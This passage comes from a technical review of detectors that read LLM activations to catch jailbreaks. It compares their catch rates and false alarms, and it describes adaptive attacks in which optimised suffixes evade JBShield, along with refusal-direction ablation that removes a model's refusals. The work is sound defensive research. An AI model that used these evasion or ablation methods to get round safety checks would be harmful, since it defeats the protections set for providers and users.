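Each score needs its own direction. For the toxic direction, Zhang and colleagues randomly pair 30 harmful prompts with 30 benign ones and subtract the last-token activations within each pair. They then use singular value decomposition to find the one direction that best accounts for all 30 differences. When the differences mostly point the same way, this direction is close to their average, so the toxic direction is similar to the refusal direction. The jailbreak direction comes from the same procedure with 30 jailbreak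 prompts and 30 plain harmful ones.

For each direction, JBShield uses the layer at which the two kinds of prompt have the lowest average cosine similarity. A new prompt with activation x then gets two scores:

toxic score = cos(x − mean benign activation, toxic direction)

jailbreak score = cos(x − mean harmful activation, jailbreak direction)

Each formula uses x from the layer chosen for that direction. Each threshold is the value that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate on the same small calibration set.

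To see what the directions represent, Zhang and colleagues found the vocabulary words most closely aligned with each one. At layer 24 of Mistral-7B, the toxic direction from plain harmful prompts aligned with "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak directions aligned with "yes" and "sure" for PAIR, "character" and "persona" for AutoDAN, and "decode" for harmful requests in Base64 (a way of encoding text as letters and digits). They conclude that models detect the harm in jailbreak prompts, but that the jailbreak signal overrides this detection.

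That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Recomputing the toxic direction from jailbreak and benign prompts still gave "caution" and "warning" for suffix attacks and PAIR. But jailbreaks collected from the internet gave "understood" and "received", and Puzzler, an attack that only hints at the harmful request, gave fragments such as "bekan" and "pdata". Those directions may mostly reflect how the prompts are written.

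The suffix result also seems to conflict with the finding that suffixes push the projection down to harmless levels. Part of the difference may come from how JBShield computes its score. It subtracts the average benign activation and then takes a cosine, which ignores length. A prompt whose activation differs only slightly from the benign average can therefore still score high if the difference points in the toxic direction.

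The researchers tested JBShield on nine attacks and five models: Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their dataset had 850 benign prompts, 850 harmful ones and 32,600 jailbreaks. The average accuracy was 0.95 and the average F1 score was 0.94. The F1 score combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of flags that are correct. All the benign prompts came from Alpaca, which contains few requests that resemble attacks, so this dataset is an easy test of false alarms.

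More calibration data didn't reliably improve accuracy. On Mistral-7B, accuracy on PAIR rose from 0.55 with 10 prompts of each kind to 0.84 with 30, then fell to 0.79 with 50. Accuracy on jailbreaks from the internet fell from 0.90 with 10 prompts to 0.81 with 50. Accuracy on Base64 attacks stayed at 0.99 throughout, unsurprisingly, since those prompts look nothing like ordinary text.

When JBShield detects a jailbreak, it can also correct the model's response by adding the toxic direction to the activations and subtracting the jailbreak direction. It sets the strength of each change to the average gap between the relevant sets of calibration prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

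The main practical weakness is that each attack has its own jailbreak direction and best layer. Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that the defender therefore needs examples of an attack in advance and has to know which attack to check for. Because detection requires two high scores, an informed attacker can also easily evade it by lowering either one.

### Measuring distance from ordinary prompts

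Derya and Sunar propose Representation Trajectory Verification, a detector that needs no examples of jailbreaks. It learns what ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful prompts look like, and flags any prompt that resembles neither.

They developed the detector after comparing attack prompts with ordinary ones at two layers of Llama-3-8B. Ordinary harmful and harmless prompts differed clearly in their similarity to the refusal direction, and each group stayed on its own side from layer 18 to layer 32. Unlike either ordinary group, prompts with an adversarial suffix fell between the two at layer 18 and moved towards the harmful group by layer 32.

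To detect such a path, one needs a measure of how unusual a combination of numbers is. With a single number, the natural measure is how many standard deviations it lies from the average. Mahalanobis distance extends this to several numbers and takes into account which of them normally rise and fall together:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of numbers for the new prompt, μ is the average list for ordinary prompts, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together.

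Suppose that a detector measures the similarity to the refusal direction at two layers. On ordinary prompts, both numbers average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Now compare two new prompts:

- Prompt A scores (0.4, 0.4). Both numbers are one standard deviation above average, which is common because they usually rise together. Its Mahalanobis distance is about 1.1.
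- Prompt B scores (0.4, 0.2). Each number is again one standard deviation from average, but in opposite directions, which is rare. Its distance is about 3.2.

Both prompts are the same straight-line distance from the average, and neither has an unusual value at either layer, but B is suspicious because its combination of values at the two layers is unusual.

Representation Trajectory Verification applies this idea to 15 numbers. It works in five steps:

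1. Compute a refusal direction at each of layers 18, 25 and 32 as a difference in means, using 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca.
2. For each prompt, compute the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at each of the last five tokens. Three layers and five tokens give 15 numbers.
3. Calculate the average and the covariance of these numbers for the harmless calibration prompts, and do the same separately for the harmful ones. Because 100 prompts are few for estimating a covariance matrix of this size, the method uses a standard correction (Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage) to keep the estimate stable.
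4. For a new prompt, measure the Mahalanobis distance to the harmless group and to the harmful group, and keep the smaller one.
5. Flag the prompt if that distance is above the 95th percentile for the calibration prompts, which aims for 5% false alarms.

Because the detector keeps the smaller distance, it flags jailbreaks rather than all harmful requests. A plain request for bomb instructions is close to the harmful group, so the detector lets it through, and the model has to refuse it on its own.

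Derya and Sunar define the refusal direction as harmful minus harmless, which should give harmful prompts the higher similarities, but they report positive similarities for harmless prompts and negative ones for harmful prompts. This doesn't affect the detector, because Mahalanobis distance stays the same if every similarity changes sign.

They tested the method on 100 harmless prompts, 100 harmful ones and 164 prompts with suffixes that they had optimised to get past JBShield. The median distance was 2.7 for both harmless and harmful prompts, and 7.1 for the attacks. Ordinary prompts score well above zero because small deviations in 15 numbers add up. The AUROC was 0.99, and at the chosen threshold the detector caught all 164 attacks. It also flagged 3% of the harmful prompts and 7% of the harmless ones, which is a lot for everyday Alpaca requests. The test didn't include pseudo-harmful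 prompts, which could easily score between ordinary prompts and attacks.

Much simpler versions did nearly as well on this attack. Using the five tokens at layer 18 alone gave an AUROC of 0.992 and caught 98% of the attacks. Adding layer 32 raised the AUROC to 0.996, and then adding layer 25 lowered it to 0.995. The number of tokens mattered more. Using all three layers but only the last token gave an AUROC of 0.976 and caught 93% of the attacks.

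The method also works with little calibration data. With 20 prompts in each group, it still caught every attack. With 10, the covariance estimate became unreliable, the threshold more than doubled, and the catch rate fell to 79%.

Derya and Sunar also ran the detector, without recalibrating it, on 50 prompts from each of the nine attacks in the JBShield study. The table compares its detection accuracy, in per cent, with JBShield's on Llama-3-8B.

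| Attack | JBShield | Representation Trajectory Verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks from the internet | 91 | 96 |
| Adversarial suffix, gradient search | 98 | 88 |
| Template with suffix, random search | 100 | 100 |
| AutoDAN | 97 | 72 |
| PAIR | 77 | 58 |
| DrAttack (splits up the request) | 97 | 100 |
| Puzzler | 99 | 100 |
| Translation into Zulu | 99 | 100 |
| Base64 | 97 | 100 |

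The detector matched or beat JBShield on six of the nine attacks, which is notable because JBShield was given 30 examples of each attack and the detector was given none. The pattern of successes is less encouraging, because the detector was perfect on prompts in Zulu and Base64, which differ greatly from the English requests in Alpaca and HarmBench whatever they ask for. A harmless question in Zulu might also be far from both groups, but the experiment didn't include any. The detector did worst on AutoDAN and PAIR, whose prompts are fluent English and resemble what ordinary users write.

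All of this evidence comes from Llama-3-8B. The choice of layers 18, 25 and 32 is specific to it, so a defender would have to repeat the search for any other model.

### Training a classifier on the activations

A defender can train a classifier to combine the signals instead of choosing a formula. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2025) uses the projection of the last token's activation onto the refusal direction at every layer. It also uses the outputs of support vector machines, which are classifiers that learn a boundary between two groups of points. Its support vector machines can learn curved boundaries, in case the difference between harmful and harmless prompts doesn't lie along a straight line.

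Goren and colleagues train one support vector machine per layer at each of eight token positions, the first three and last five in the prompt. For a model with 32 layers, that makes 256 support vector machines. They keep the 16 most accurate, each of which estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful. A random forest then combines the 32 projections and 16 probabilities into one score. The forest has 50 small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. They set the threshold to favour precision, so few flags are wrong but more attacks are missed.

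The detector adds little computation because it uses activations the model computes anyway. Training the detector took about three minutes for the largest models. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlignTree roughly halved the total time to process 100 requests for malicious code, because the model didn't have to answer the prompts the detector blocked.

The tests covered nine models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attack success rate fell from 91% to 4% on MalwareGen (a set of requests for malicious code), from 51% to 6% on PAIR, and from 48% to zero on AutoDAN. It fell only from 50% to 41% on PromptInject, which tells the model to ignore its previous instructions.

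PAIR and AutoDAN are favourable tests for AlignTree, because its training data included other prompts from both attacks. This seems to explain most of its benefit on Gemma-3-4B, where the attack success rate fell from 36% to 13% on PAIR and from 16% to zero on AutoDAN, but barely changed on MalwareGen (31% to 29%) or PromptInject (54% to 55%).

Goren and colleagues also trained forests on only some of the inputs. The table gives the attack success rate (%) on MalwareGen, where lower is better.

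| Inputs to the forest | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No detector | 91 | 9 | 24 |
| Refusal projections only | 89 | 5 | 21 |
| Curved classifiers only | 33 | 2 | 26 |
| Projections and straight-line classifiers | 61 | 7 | 8 |
| Projections and curved classifiers (AlignTree) | 4 | 5 | 10 |

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the refusal projections were almost useless by themselves, even though the forest received them from every layer. Goren and colleagues attribute this to weak safety training. The model answers 91% of requests for malicious code, so there is little refusal for a detector to detect. On Llama-3.1-8B, which refuses most such requests, the projections alone did as well as the full method, but there were few successful attacks to stop. A detector that relies only on the refusal direction may therefore help least on models with weak safety training, where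 detection is most needed.

The projections still helped. On Qwen, combining them with the curved classifiers reduced the rate from 33% to 4%. The evidence for curved boundaries is less consistent, because straight-line classifiers did slightly better on Gemma-3-12B.

In tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, AlignTree caused no additional refusals on four sets of common-sense and science questions. These results don't show how often it would block harmless prompts that look harmful. The common-sense and science questions look nothing like attacks, and XSTest's safe questions, which do look harmful, were used to train the forest rather than to test it.

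### Reading the raw activations

SALO uses a model's full activations instead of a refusal direction. Hu and colleagues had found that the signal that triggers refusal is strongest just after the harmful word, at a position that varies from prompt to prompt. They therefore give the detector the activations of every token over a window of middle layers, and it learns which patterns to detect. The window covers layers 10 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and layers 5 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B.

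The detector is a small convolutional network, a kind often used to find shapes in images. It slides filters across a grid of activations, with layers along one side and tokens along the other. Each filter covers three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens, and gives a high response wherever the activations match its learned pattern. SALO keeps only each filter's highest response across the grid, and a final linear step turns these into a score. The detector has fewer than 20 million parameters.

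Hu and colleagues trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and ToxicChat, two public collections of safe and unsafe requests. They removed prompts labelled as jailbreaks, so good results on attacks should reflect what SALO learned from ordinary harmful requests.

The table compares the refusal-direction detector with a linear probe, which scores a prompt with one learned weighted sum. Each detector's threshold is set so that it flags 10% of XSTest's safe questions. The middle four columns give the percentage of prompts caught.

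| Model | Detector | Plain harmful requests | Prefill | Suffix | AutoDAN | AUROC on XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Linear probe | 99.0 | 96.5 | 82.9 | 99.2 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 98.8 | 0.946 |
| Mistral-7B | Linear probe | 98.7 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 32.0 | 0.970 |
| Mistral-7B | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 0.932 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Linear probe | 93.4 | 87.3 | 64.2 | 98.8 | 0.949 |
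| Llama-3.1-8B | SALO | 98.3 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 | 0.948 |

The Mistral results matter most because Mistral is the easiest of the three models to jailbreak. Without a detector, it resisted 45% of the suffix attacks, 15% of the prefill attacks and 3% of the AutoDAN prompts. SALO caught 96.5% of the suffix attacks, compared with 71.0% for the probe. The paper's text reports a lead of up to 75% on suffix attacks, but its table shows 25.5 percentage points. SALO's largest gain over the probe was on AutoDAN, where the probe caught only 32.0%.

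On Qwen, the two detectors performed similarly. The probe separated XSTest's safe and unsafe questions better than SALO on Mistral, and about equally well on Llama. SALO's advantage is therefore in robustness to attacks, not in recognising harm in ordinary prompts.

SALO caught prefill attacks, which leave the prompt's activations unchanged, at least as often as plain harmful requests. Suffixes reduced detection on Llama from 98.3% to 85.4%. A suffix changes the closing tokens, where some filters may have responded most strongly. It also adds tokens, which may trigger filters that count towards a harmless classification.

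Keeping the highest response was essential. When Hu and colleagues averaged the responses instead, detection of AutoDAN on Llama fell from 100% to zero, presumably because averaging over hundreds of tokens diluted the signal from a few. The shape of the filters mattered much less. A version that looked at one token and one layer at a time still caught 80.0% of suffix attacks and 98.0% of AutoDAN prompts, and did slightly better than the full design on plain requests. Most of SALO's resistance to attack seems to come from searching the whole prompt for the strongest signal, which a much simpler detector could also do.

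The choice of layers didn't matter much either, as long as the window covered enough of the middle of the network. On Qwen, shifting it to layers 12 to 22 made little difference, but narrowing it to layers 10 to 15 lowered the AUROC on XSTest from 0.946 to 0.860.

A threshold that flags one in ten safe questions would be far too low for most services. Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary traffic would cause far fewer false alarms, because XSTest's safe questions are designed to resemble harmful ones. That is plausible, but these experiments don't measure it.

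A detector that reads raw activations could also work on models that rarely refuse. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) studied base models, which have had no safety training, and an "abliterated" Llama-3.1-8B, modified to remove its safety behaviour. They stacked the activations from many prompts into a three-dimensional block and split it into a few recurring patterns. They then fed the strength of each pattern in a prompt to a small classifier. Jailbreak and benign prompts formed separate clusters across the models.

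They also used the classifier to find the layers where the jailbreak signal was strongest and made the abliterated model skip them. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. Because the abliterated model has lost the ability to refuse, the clusters can't reflect refusal. They could reflect harm or the elaborate style of jailbreak prompts, and a detector that learned the style would miss an attack written in plain language.

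## How many attacks do the detectors catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms?

In the most thorough measurement at a 1% false-alarm rate, Llorente-Saguer's detector caught about 80% of harmful prompts in small open models. Those prompts were plain requests in English, not jailbreaks. There is little evidence on jailbreaks at such a low false-alarm rate, and the clearest result comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters.

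### Plain harmful requests

Llorente-Saguer tested 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. They were a base model, a chat model and an abliterated version of the chat model from each family. For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, and used 50 more of each to choose the layer. The test set had 670 harmful prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and 750 harmless ones, made up of 500 from Alpaca and XSTest's 250 safe questions.

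Base models have no chat template, so the detector has no closing tokens to read. Instead, it combines the activations of all the prompt's tokens into one list by taking the largest value of each entry. For example, if the first entries for a three-token prompt are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, the first number in the combined list is 1.5.

The direction starts as a difference in means. An optimiser then adjusts it to raise this average, taken over every pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt:

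average of σ(w · (x₊ − x₋))

Here w is the direction, x₊ is the combined list for the harmful prompt, x₋ is the one for the harmless prompt, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A pair contributes almost 1 if the harmful prompt scores well above the harmless one, and almost 0 if it scores well below. The average over pairs is therefore a smooth approximation of AUROC, so an optimiser can improve it in small steps.

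The resulting directions had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The catch rate ranged from 71% in the Gemma-3 base model to 89% in the abliterated Llama-3.2.

Llorente-Saguer ran four existing detectors on the same prompts. Three (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma) are separate language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained to classify unsafe text. The fourth, Latent Guard, uses the chat model's own activations. The last three columns give the percentage of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false alarm rate, first on the whole test set and then on HarmBench prompts, with the threshold set on one kind of harmless prompt at a time.

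| Detector | AUROC | All prompts | HarmBench against Alpaca | HarmBench against XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 86.9 |
| Fitted direction | 0.982 | 79.7 | 59.6 | 76.9 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6 | 49.1 | 31.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4 | 84.5 | 30.5 |

ShieldGemma's poor overall result comes from XSTest. ShieldGemma separates harmful prompts from everyday instructions quite well, but it scores many pseudo-harmful questions so high that a threshold that lets them through also lets through most of the harmful prompts.

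The comparison understates how well a direction can detect harmful prompts in a chat model. When Llorente-Saguer used the last closing token of the chat template in the four chat models, the average catch rate rose from 81% to 91%, close to Llama Guard 3's. Catch rates were also higher in the larger Qwen3.5 chat models. A difference in means caught 82% of harmful prompts in the model with 0.8 billion parameters, and between 87% and 91% in those with 2, 4 and 9 billion.

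The test also favors the direction because more than half of the harmful test prompts came from AdvBench, the source of the examples used to fit it. With Alpaca as the harmless set, the direction caught 87% of the AdvBench prompts but only 60% of those from HarmBench and 65% from JailbreakBench. WildGuard caught nearly all the prompts from all three.

Latent Guard's result looks very different from the one its creators published in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, where it was comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3 across several jailbreak methods, with a large lead on persuasion prompts. Both comparisons could be right, because the creators tested prompts that had already jailbroken the model and measured accuracy at the detector's own decision boundary, not at a fixed rate of false alarms. Llama Guard 3 may easily recognise a blunt request but miss the same request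 when an attacker surrounds it with reasons. Neither experiment shows how many persuasion prompts Latent Guard would catch at 1% false alarms, which a provider would need to know.

The figures at this threshold are also imprecise, because the threshold depends on only seven or eight of the 750 harmless prompts. For the abliterated Qwen2.5, the estimated catch rate was 72%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 84%.

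For jailbreaks, Derya and Sunar report one result at a 1% false-alarm rate. On Llama-3-8B, Representation Trajectory Verification caught all 164 of their adversarial-suffix prompts at 5% false alarms and 81% of them at 1%. They measured false alarms on only 200 ordinary prompts, so the 1% threshold depends on about two prompts. For the other detectors, the main published results are AUROCs, accuracies, or catch rates at much looser thresholds. For example, Hu and colleagues allowed SALO to flag 10% of XSTest questions.

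### What a flag is worth

Even if a detector catches most attacks, most of its flags can be wrong, because harmless prompts greatly outnumber attacks. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector with Llorente-Saguer's average rates would catch 797 of the attacks and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 7% of its 10,787 flags would be correct.

If p is the share of prompts that are attacks, T the share of attacks caught and F the false-alarm rate, then:

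share of flags that are right = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The answer depends heavily on p, which a provider rarely knows. The table keeps T at 79.7% and F at 1%.

| Attacks among a million prompts | Attacks caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 7,970 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 797 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

Catching more attacks barely raises the share of flags that are correct. In the middle row, that share would rise from 7% to 9% if the detector matched WildGuard's catch rate of 99.6%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it from 7% to 44% if the detector still caught as many attacks. It probably wouldn't, because a stricter threshold would also make it miss more of them. A test with 750 harmless prompts also can't measure a false alarm rate that low.

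A provider that blocked every flagged prompt would therefore refuse more than twelve harmless requests for every attack it stopped. A provider could instead send flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate check, as some commercial providers do. In the example, that check would examine only about 1% of the traffic.

If the second check had WildGuard's detection and false-alarm rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, it would confirm 794 of the 797 attacks and clear all but about 100 of the 9,990 false alarms. About 89% of the remaining flags would then be right. The real figure would be lower because the two checks would tend to make mistakes on the same prompts. For example, a nurse's question about lethal doses could easily set off both.

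The second check can't recover the 203 attacks that the first one missed, so a provider with a second check should choose a looser threshold for the first, which misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. Representation Trajectory Verification missed 19% of the suffix attacks at 1% false alarms and none at 5%, so the looser setting could be worthwhile if the second check can handle five times as many false alarms.

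The first check adds little delay. Llorente-Saguer measured about 4 milliseconds added per prompt for the direction and 50 to 90 milliseconds for the separate classifiers.

A provider could also review accounts that collect several flags. If false alarms occurred at random on 1% of harmless prompts, an honest user who sent ten prompts would have about a 0.4% chance of triggering two or more, while someone who sent ten plainly harmful requests would almost certainly trigger that many. But false alarms aren't random, and the nurse might trigger one every day.

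All these sums use catch rates for plain harmful requests, and the rates for jailbreaks could be much lower.

### Do the detectors find one harm signal or several?

A detector's score depends on which activations it uses. Llorente-Saguer compared two directions in the same four chat models, one from the last closing token, where Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction, and the other from the largest values across the prompt's tokens. Each averaged an AUROC of about 0.99 on the kind of activation it came from, but they were about 73 degrees apart on average. Identical directions are 0 degrees apart, and random ones in spaces of this size are nearly always close to 90.

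Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new detectors on what remained. The AUROCs of the last-token detectors fell by 0.19 to 0.40, while those of detectors that used the largest values across the prompt changed by at most 0.02. So the information that separates harmful from harmless prompts is present in more than one form, and a detector's success doesn't show which feature the model uses to recognise harm.

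The separation also persists when refusal is removed. Across the four families, the average AUROC of the abliterated models was within 0.003 of the chat models', although the gap in Qwen2.5 was 0.007. At 1% false alarms, the average catch rate was 78% in the abliterated models and 81% in the chat models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* similarly reports that the harm signal Latent Guard uses barely changed after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions.

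This is useful to a company that hosts a customised model, because the detector could still work after customisation has weakened refusal. But the base models, which never had safety training, did just as well as the chat models, with an average catch rate of 80%. Either models learn to represent harm before anyone trains them to refuse, or the detector picks up a simpler difference between the harmful and harmless prompts.

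### Harm or wording?

Before Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation at the ends of the prompts, a classifier that checked only for that punctuation separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99. The collections also differ in vocabulary, length and sentence form, and these differences are harder to remove.

The results on XSTest suggest that some of these differences matter. Its safe questions contain alarming words, so they should be harder to tell from harmful prompts than Alpaca's instructions are. All the other detectors in the comparison were worse at separating HarmBench prompts from XSTest's safe questions than from Alpaca's instructions, but the fitted direction was better. One likely reason is that XSTest consists mostly of questions, while HarmBench, AdvBench and Alpaca consist mostly of commands. A detector that gave questions lower scores could separate XSTest's safe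 questions from HarmBench prompts without recognising harm. Llorente-Saguer could have tested this with XSTest's own unsafe questions, but didn't use them.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of wording directly. They trained classifiers on last-token activations from seven Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On new prompts from the same datasets, the classifiers were nearly always at least 99% accurate. On datasets not used in training, they caught 0% to 31% of HarmBench prompts and 0.4% to 43% of AdvBench prompts.

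These results are much worse than chance, which suggests that the classifiers relied on how requests were phrased. They were trained on harmful questions and harmless commands, so they probably treated the commands in HarmBench and AdvBench as harmless. Reliance on phrasing would also explain why Llorente-Saguer's directions transferred so well from AdvBench to HarmBench and JailbreakBench, since all three datasets mostly phrase their requests as commands.

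The two papers' results differ partly because they measured success differently. Wang and colleagues kept the decision boundary fixed, while the other paper used AUROC, which doesn't depend on a boundary. A classifier could rank the new prompts fairly well and still put nearly all of them on the wrong side of its old boundary. This failure would matter in deployment, because a working detector has to fix its boundary in advance.

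In their next experiment, they had GPT-4o keep the form of the harmful prompts but replace the dangerous words with innocent ones, turning a request for a bomb into a request for bread. They trained classifiers on Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with the original prompts, then tested them on the rewritten ones. The classifiers wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the classifiers let through.

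| Model | Collection | Same phrasing as the harmful prompts | New phrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The content was equally harmless in both columns, so phrasing must explain most of the difference. Individual words also mattered. The classifiers flagged between 40% and 80% of XSTest's safe questions. A simpler classifier that counted words and short phrases, without a language model, was between 84% and 100% accurate on new prompts from the collections used for training, so high accuracy on such a test is weak evidence that a detector uses more than word counts.

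The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports a more extreme case, in which harmfulness probes had AUROCs of about 0.9 or more at the earliest saved stages of a model's training, including one close to its random starting point. A nearly untrained model can't understand harm, but different words still produce different activations in it, and a few telltale words can be enough to separate the two sets of prompts.

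Another forum analysis argues that the refusal direction itself tracks grammar more than danger. It covers nine models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters and uses 20 sets of four sentences. Each set has a harmful command (such as to write a tutorial on making a bomb), a neutral command (such as to write one on making a candle), and a harmful and a neutral statement about the same things. Whether a sentence was a command or a statement affected its score about eight times as much as whether it was harmful.

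That evidence is weaker than it seems. The direction came from stock reply phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", averaged over all their tokens, so it differs from the vector that Arditi and colleagues found by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. A refusal direction that distinguishes commands from statements also isn't necessarily flawed, since a model has nothing to refuse when a user states a fact.

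The analysis includes a second direction, built from pairs of harmful and neutral commands, and harm had almost no effect on that one either. But this direction comes from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, normally after subtracting their average. If the analysis subtracted the average, it discarded the average difference between the harmful and neutral commands, which a difference in means keeps.

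The experiments by Wang and colleagues are better controlled, but they don't prove that activations lack usable information about harm. The classifiers' training data included no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so training didn't penalize them for relying on phrasing. Hu and colleagues trained a linear probe on more varied requests, and it did much better, even on XSTest's similarly worded safe and unsafe questions.

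Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the answers were correct for at least 96.5% of the prompts in every collection. So the models can identify harm, at least in this easy test, which didn't include XSTest or the rewritten prompts. The more likely cause is the training data. A detector fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca alone will probably learn how those two collections are written, so a defender should add harmless prompts with the same form and vocabulary as the harmful ones.

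### When the attacker knows about the detector

Most tests use attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. A determined attacker may know which detector a service uses and try to get past both the detector and the model's refusal. Researchers have tested three of the detectors against simulated attackers of this kind, who had full access to the model and the detector. An attacker who can only send prompts would have a harder task.

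Of these detectors, JBShield held up worst. Its creators reported that no attacks succeeded on Llama-3-8B, even when the attacker accounted for the detector. Derya and Sunar then tried a different attack on the same model. They counted a prompt as successful if JBShield didn't flag it and the model gave a harmful answer. Across five settings, 41% to 53% of the attack prompts succeeded. The most effective setting produced attack prompts for 88 of 100 harmful requests, so it worked on about 47 of the 100.

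Calibrating JBShield on more examples didn't steadily reduce the attack's success rate. When Derya and Sunar repeated the attack with 10 to 50 calibration examples of each kind, the rate varied from 44% to 64%. JBShield's correction step helped more, lowering the rate to 31% at the standard calibration and 38% at the worst.

Representation Trajectory Verification did much better in a test by the same researchers. Their strongest informed attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. However, the detector's threshold was set with a target of 5% false alarms, and attacks would probably succeed more often at 1%. The test also used only one kind of attack, adversarial suffixes, on one model. Fluent prompts like PAIR's might work better, since many of them got past the detector without being designed to.

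Hu and colleagues report a similar figure for SALO, which still detected 84.3% of the informed attacker's prompts on a sample of AdvBench requests. Of the attacks, 7% succeeded. Many of the prompts that got past the detector had lost their original meaning, so the model's answers were useless to the attacker. For example, one request about manipulating markets had turned into a nonsensical question about a programming tool. But the simulated attacker prioritized avoiding detection over obtaining a harmful answer, and one that balanced the two differently might have succeeded more often.

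The two 7% figures and JBShield's 0% all come from the detectors' own designers. Designers may stop looking for attacks once their own attempts fail, while an outside team has a reason to keep going. Derya and Sunar weren't neutral either, since they were proposing a rival detector, but if their attack works, JBShield's claim fails whatever their motive. They also point out that JBShield's designers hadn't described their own informed attack in detail or released code for it, which made the original result hard to check.

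Independent testers could attack Representation Trajectory Verification and SALO with the same persistence, using fluent prompts as well as suffixes, and testing on models the designers didn't choose. They could also measure the catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, which none of these tests does. That would take many more harmless prompts. If a detector flags 7 out of 750, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 2%. With 100 flags out of 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. The harmless prompts should come from real traffic and include enough pseudo-harmful ones to show which users' requests would be wrongly flagged.

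## How can over-refusal be cut without removing refusal of harmful requests?

Ablating a model's refusal direction stops it from refusing harmless requests, but also removes nearly all of its justified refusals. When Wang and colleagues ablated the direction in Llama-2-7B in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, compliance rose from 14.8% to 100% on harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset, and from 2.3% to 93.0% on harmful prompts.

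They then tried a false-refusal vector, aimed more narrowly at wrongly refused prompts. It is the mean activation on pseudo-harmful prompts that the model refuses, minus the mean on plainly harmless prompts. Ablating it also raised compliance on the OR-Bench prompts to 100%, but the model now answered 46.1% of harmful prompts. In preliminary tests, vectors computed from XSTest or from OKTest (another set of safe questions with alarming words) had the same problem.

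This is expected, because the model refuses both the harmful prompts and these pseudo-harmful ones. Subtracting the average activation for plainly harmless prompts from the average for either group gives a vector that includes whatever goes with refusing in general, so ablating one vector removes part of the other.

Models other than Llama-2 have the same problem. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering models to comply with benign requests also lowered their refusal rate on harmful ones, from 86% to 30% in Llama-3-8B and from 90% to 68% in Gemma-7B. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that over-refusal varies by task, and that ablating one general refusal direction removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones.

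A narrower edit can work only if the model represents harmful and over-refused prompts differently somewhere. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted last-token activations from Llama-2-7B for both kinds of prompt. The two groups were visibly apart at layer 13 and overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. But such a plot keeps only a few of the thousands of dimensions, so prompts that overlap in it may still differ in ways an edit can use.

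### Taking the refusal direction out of the vector

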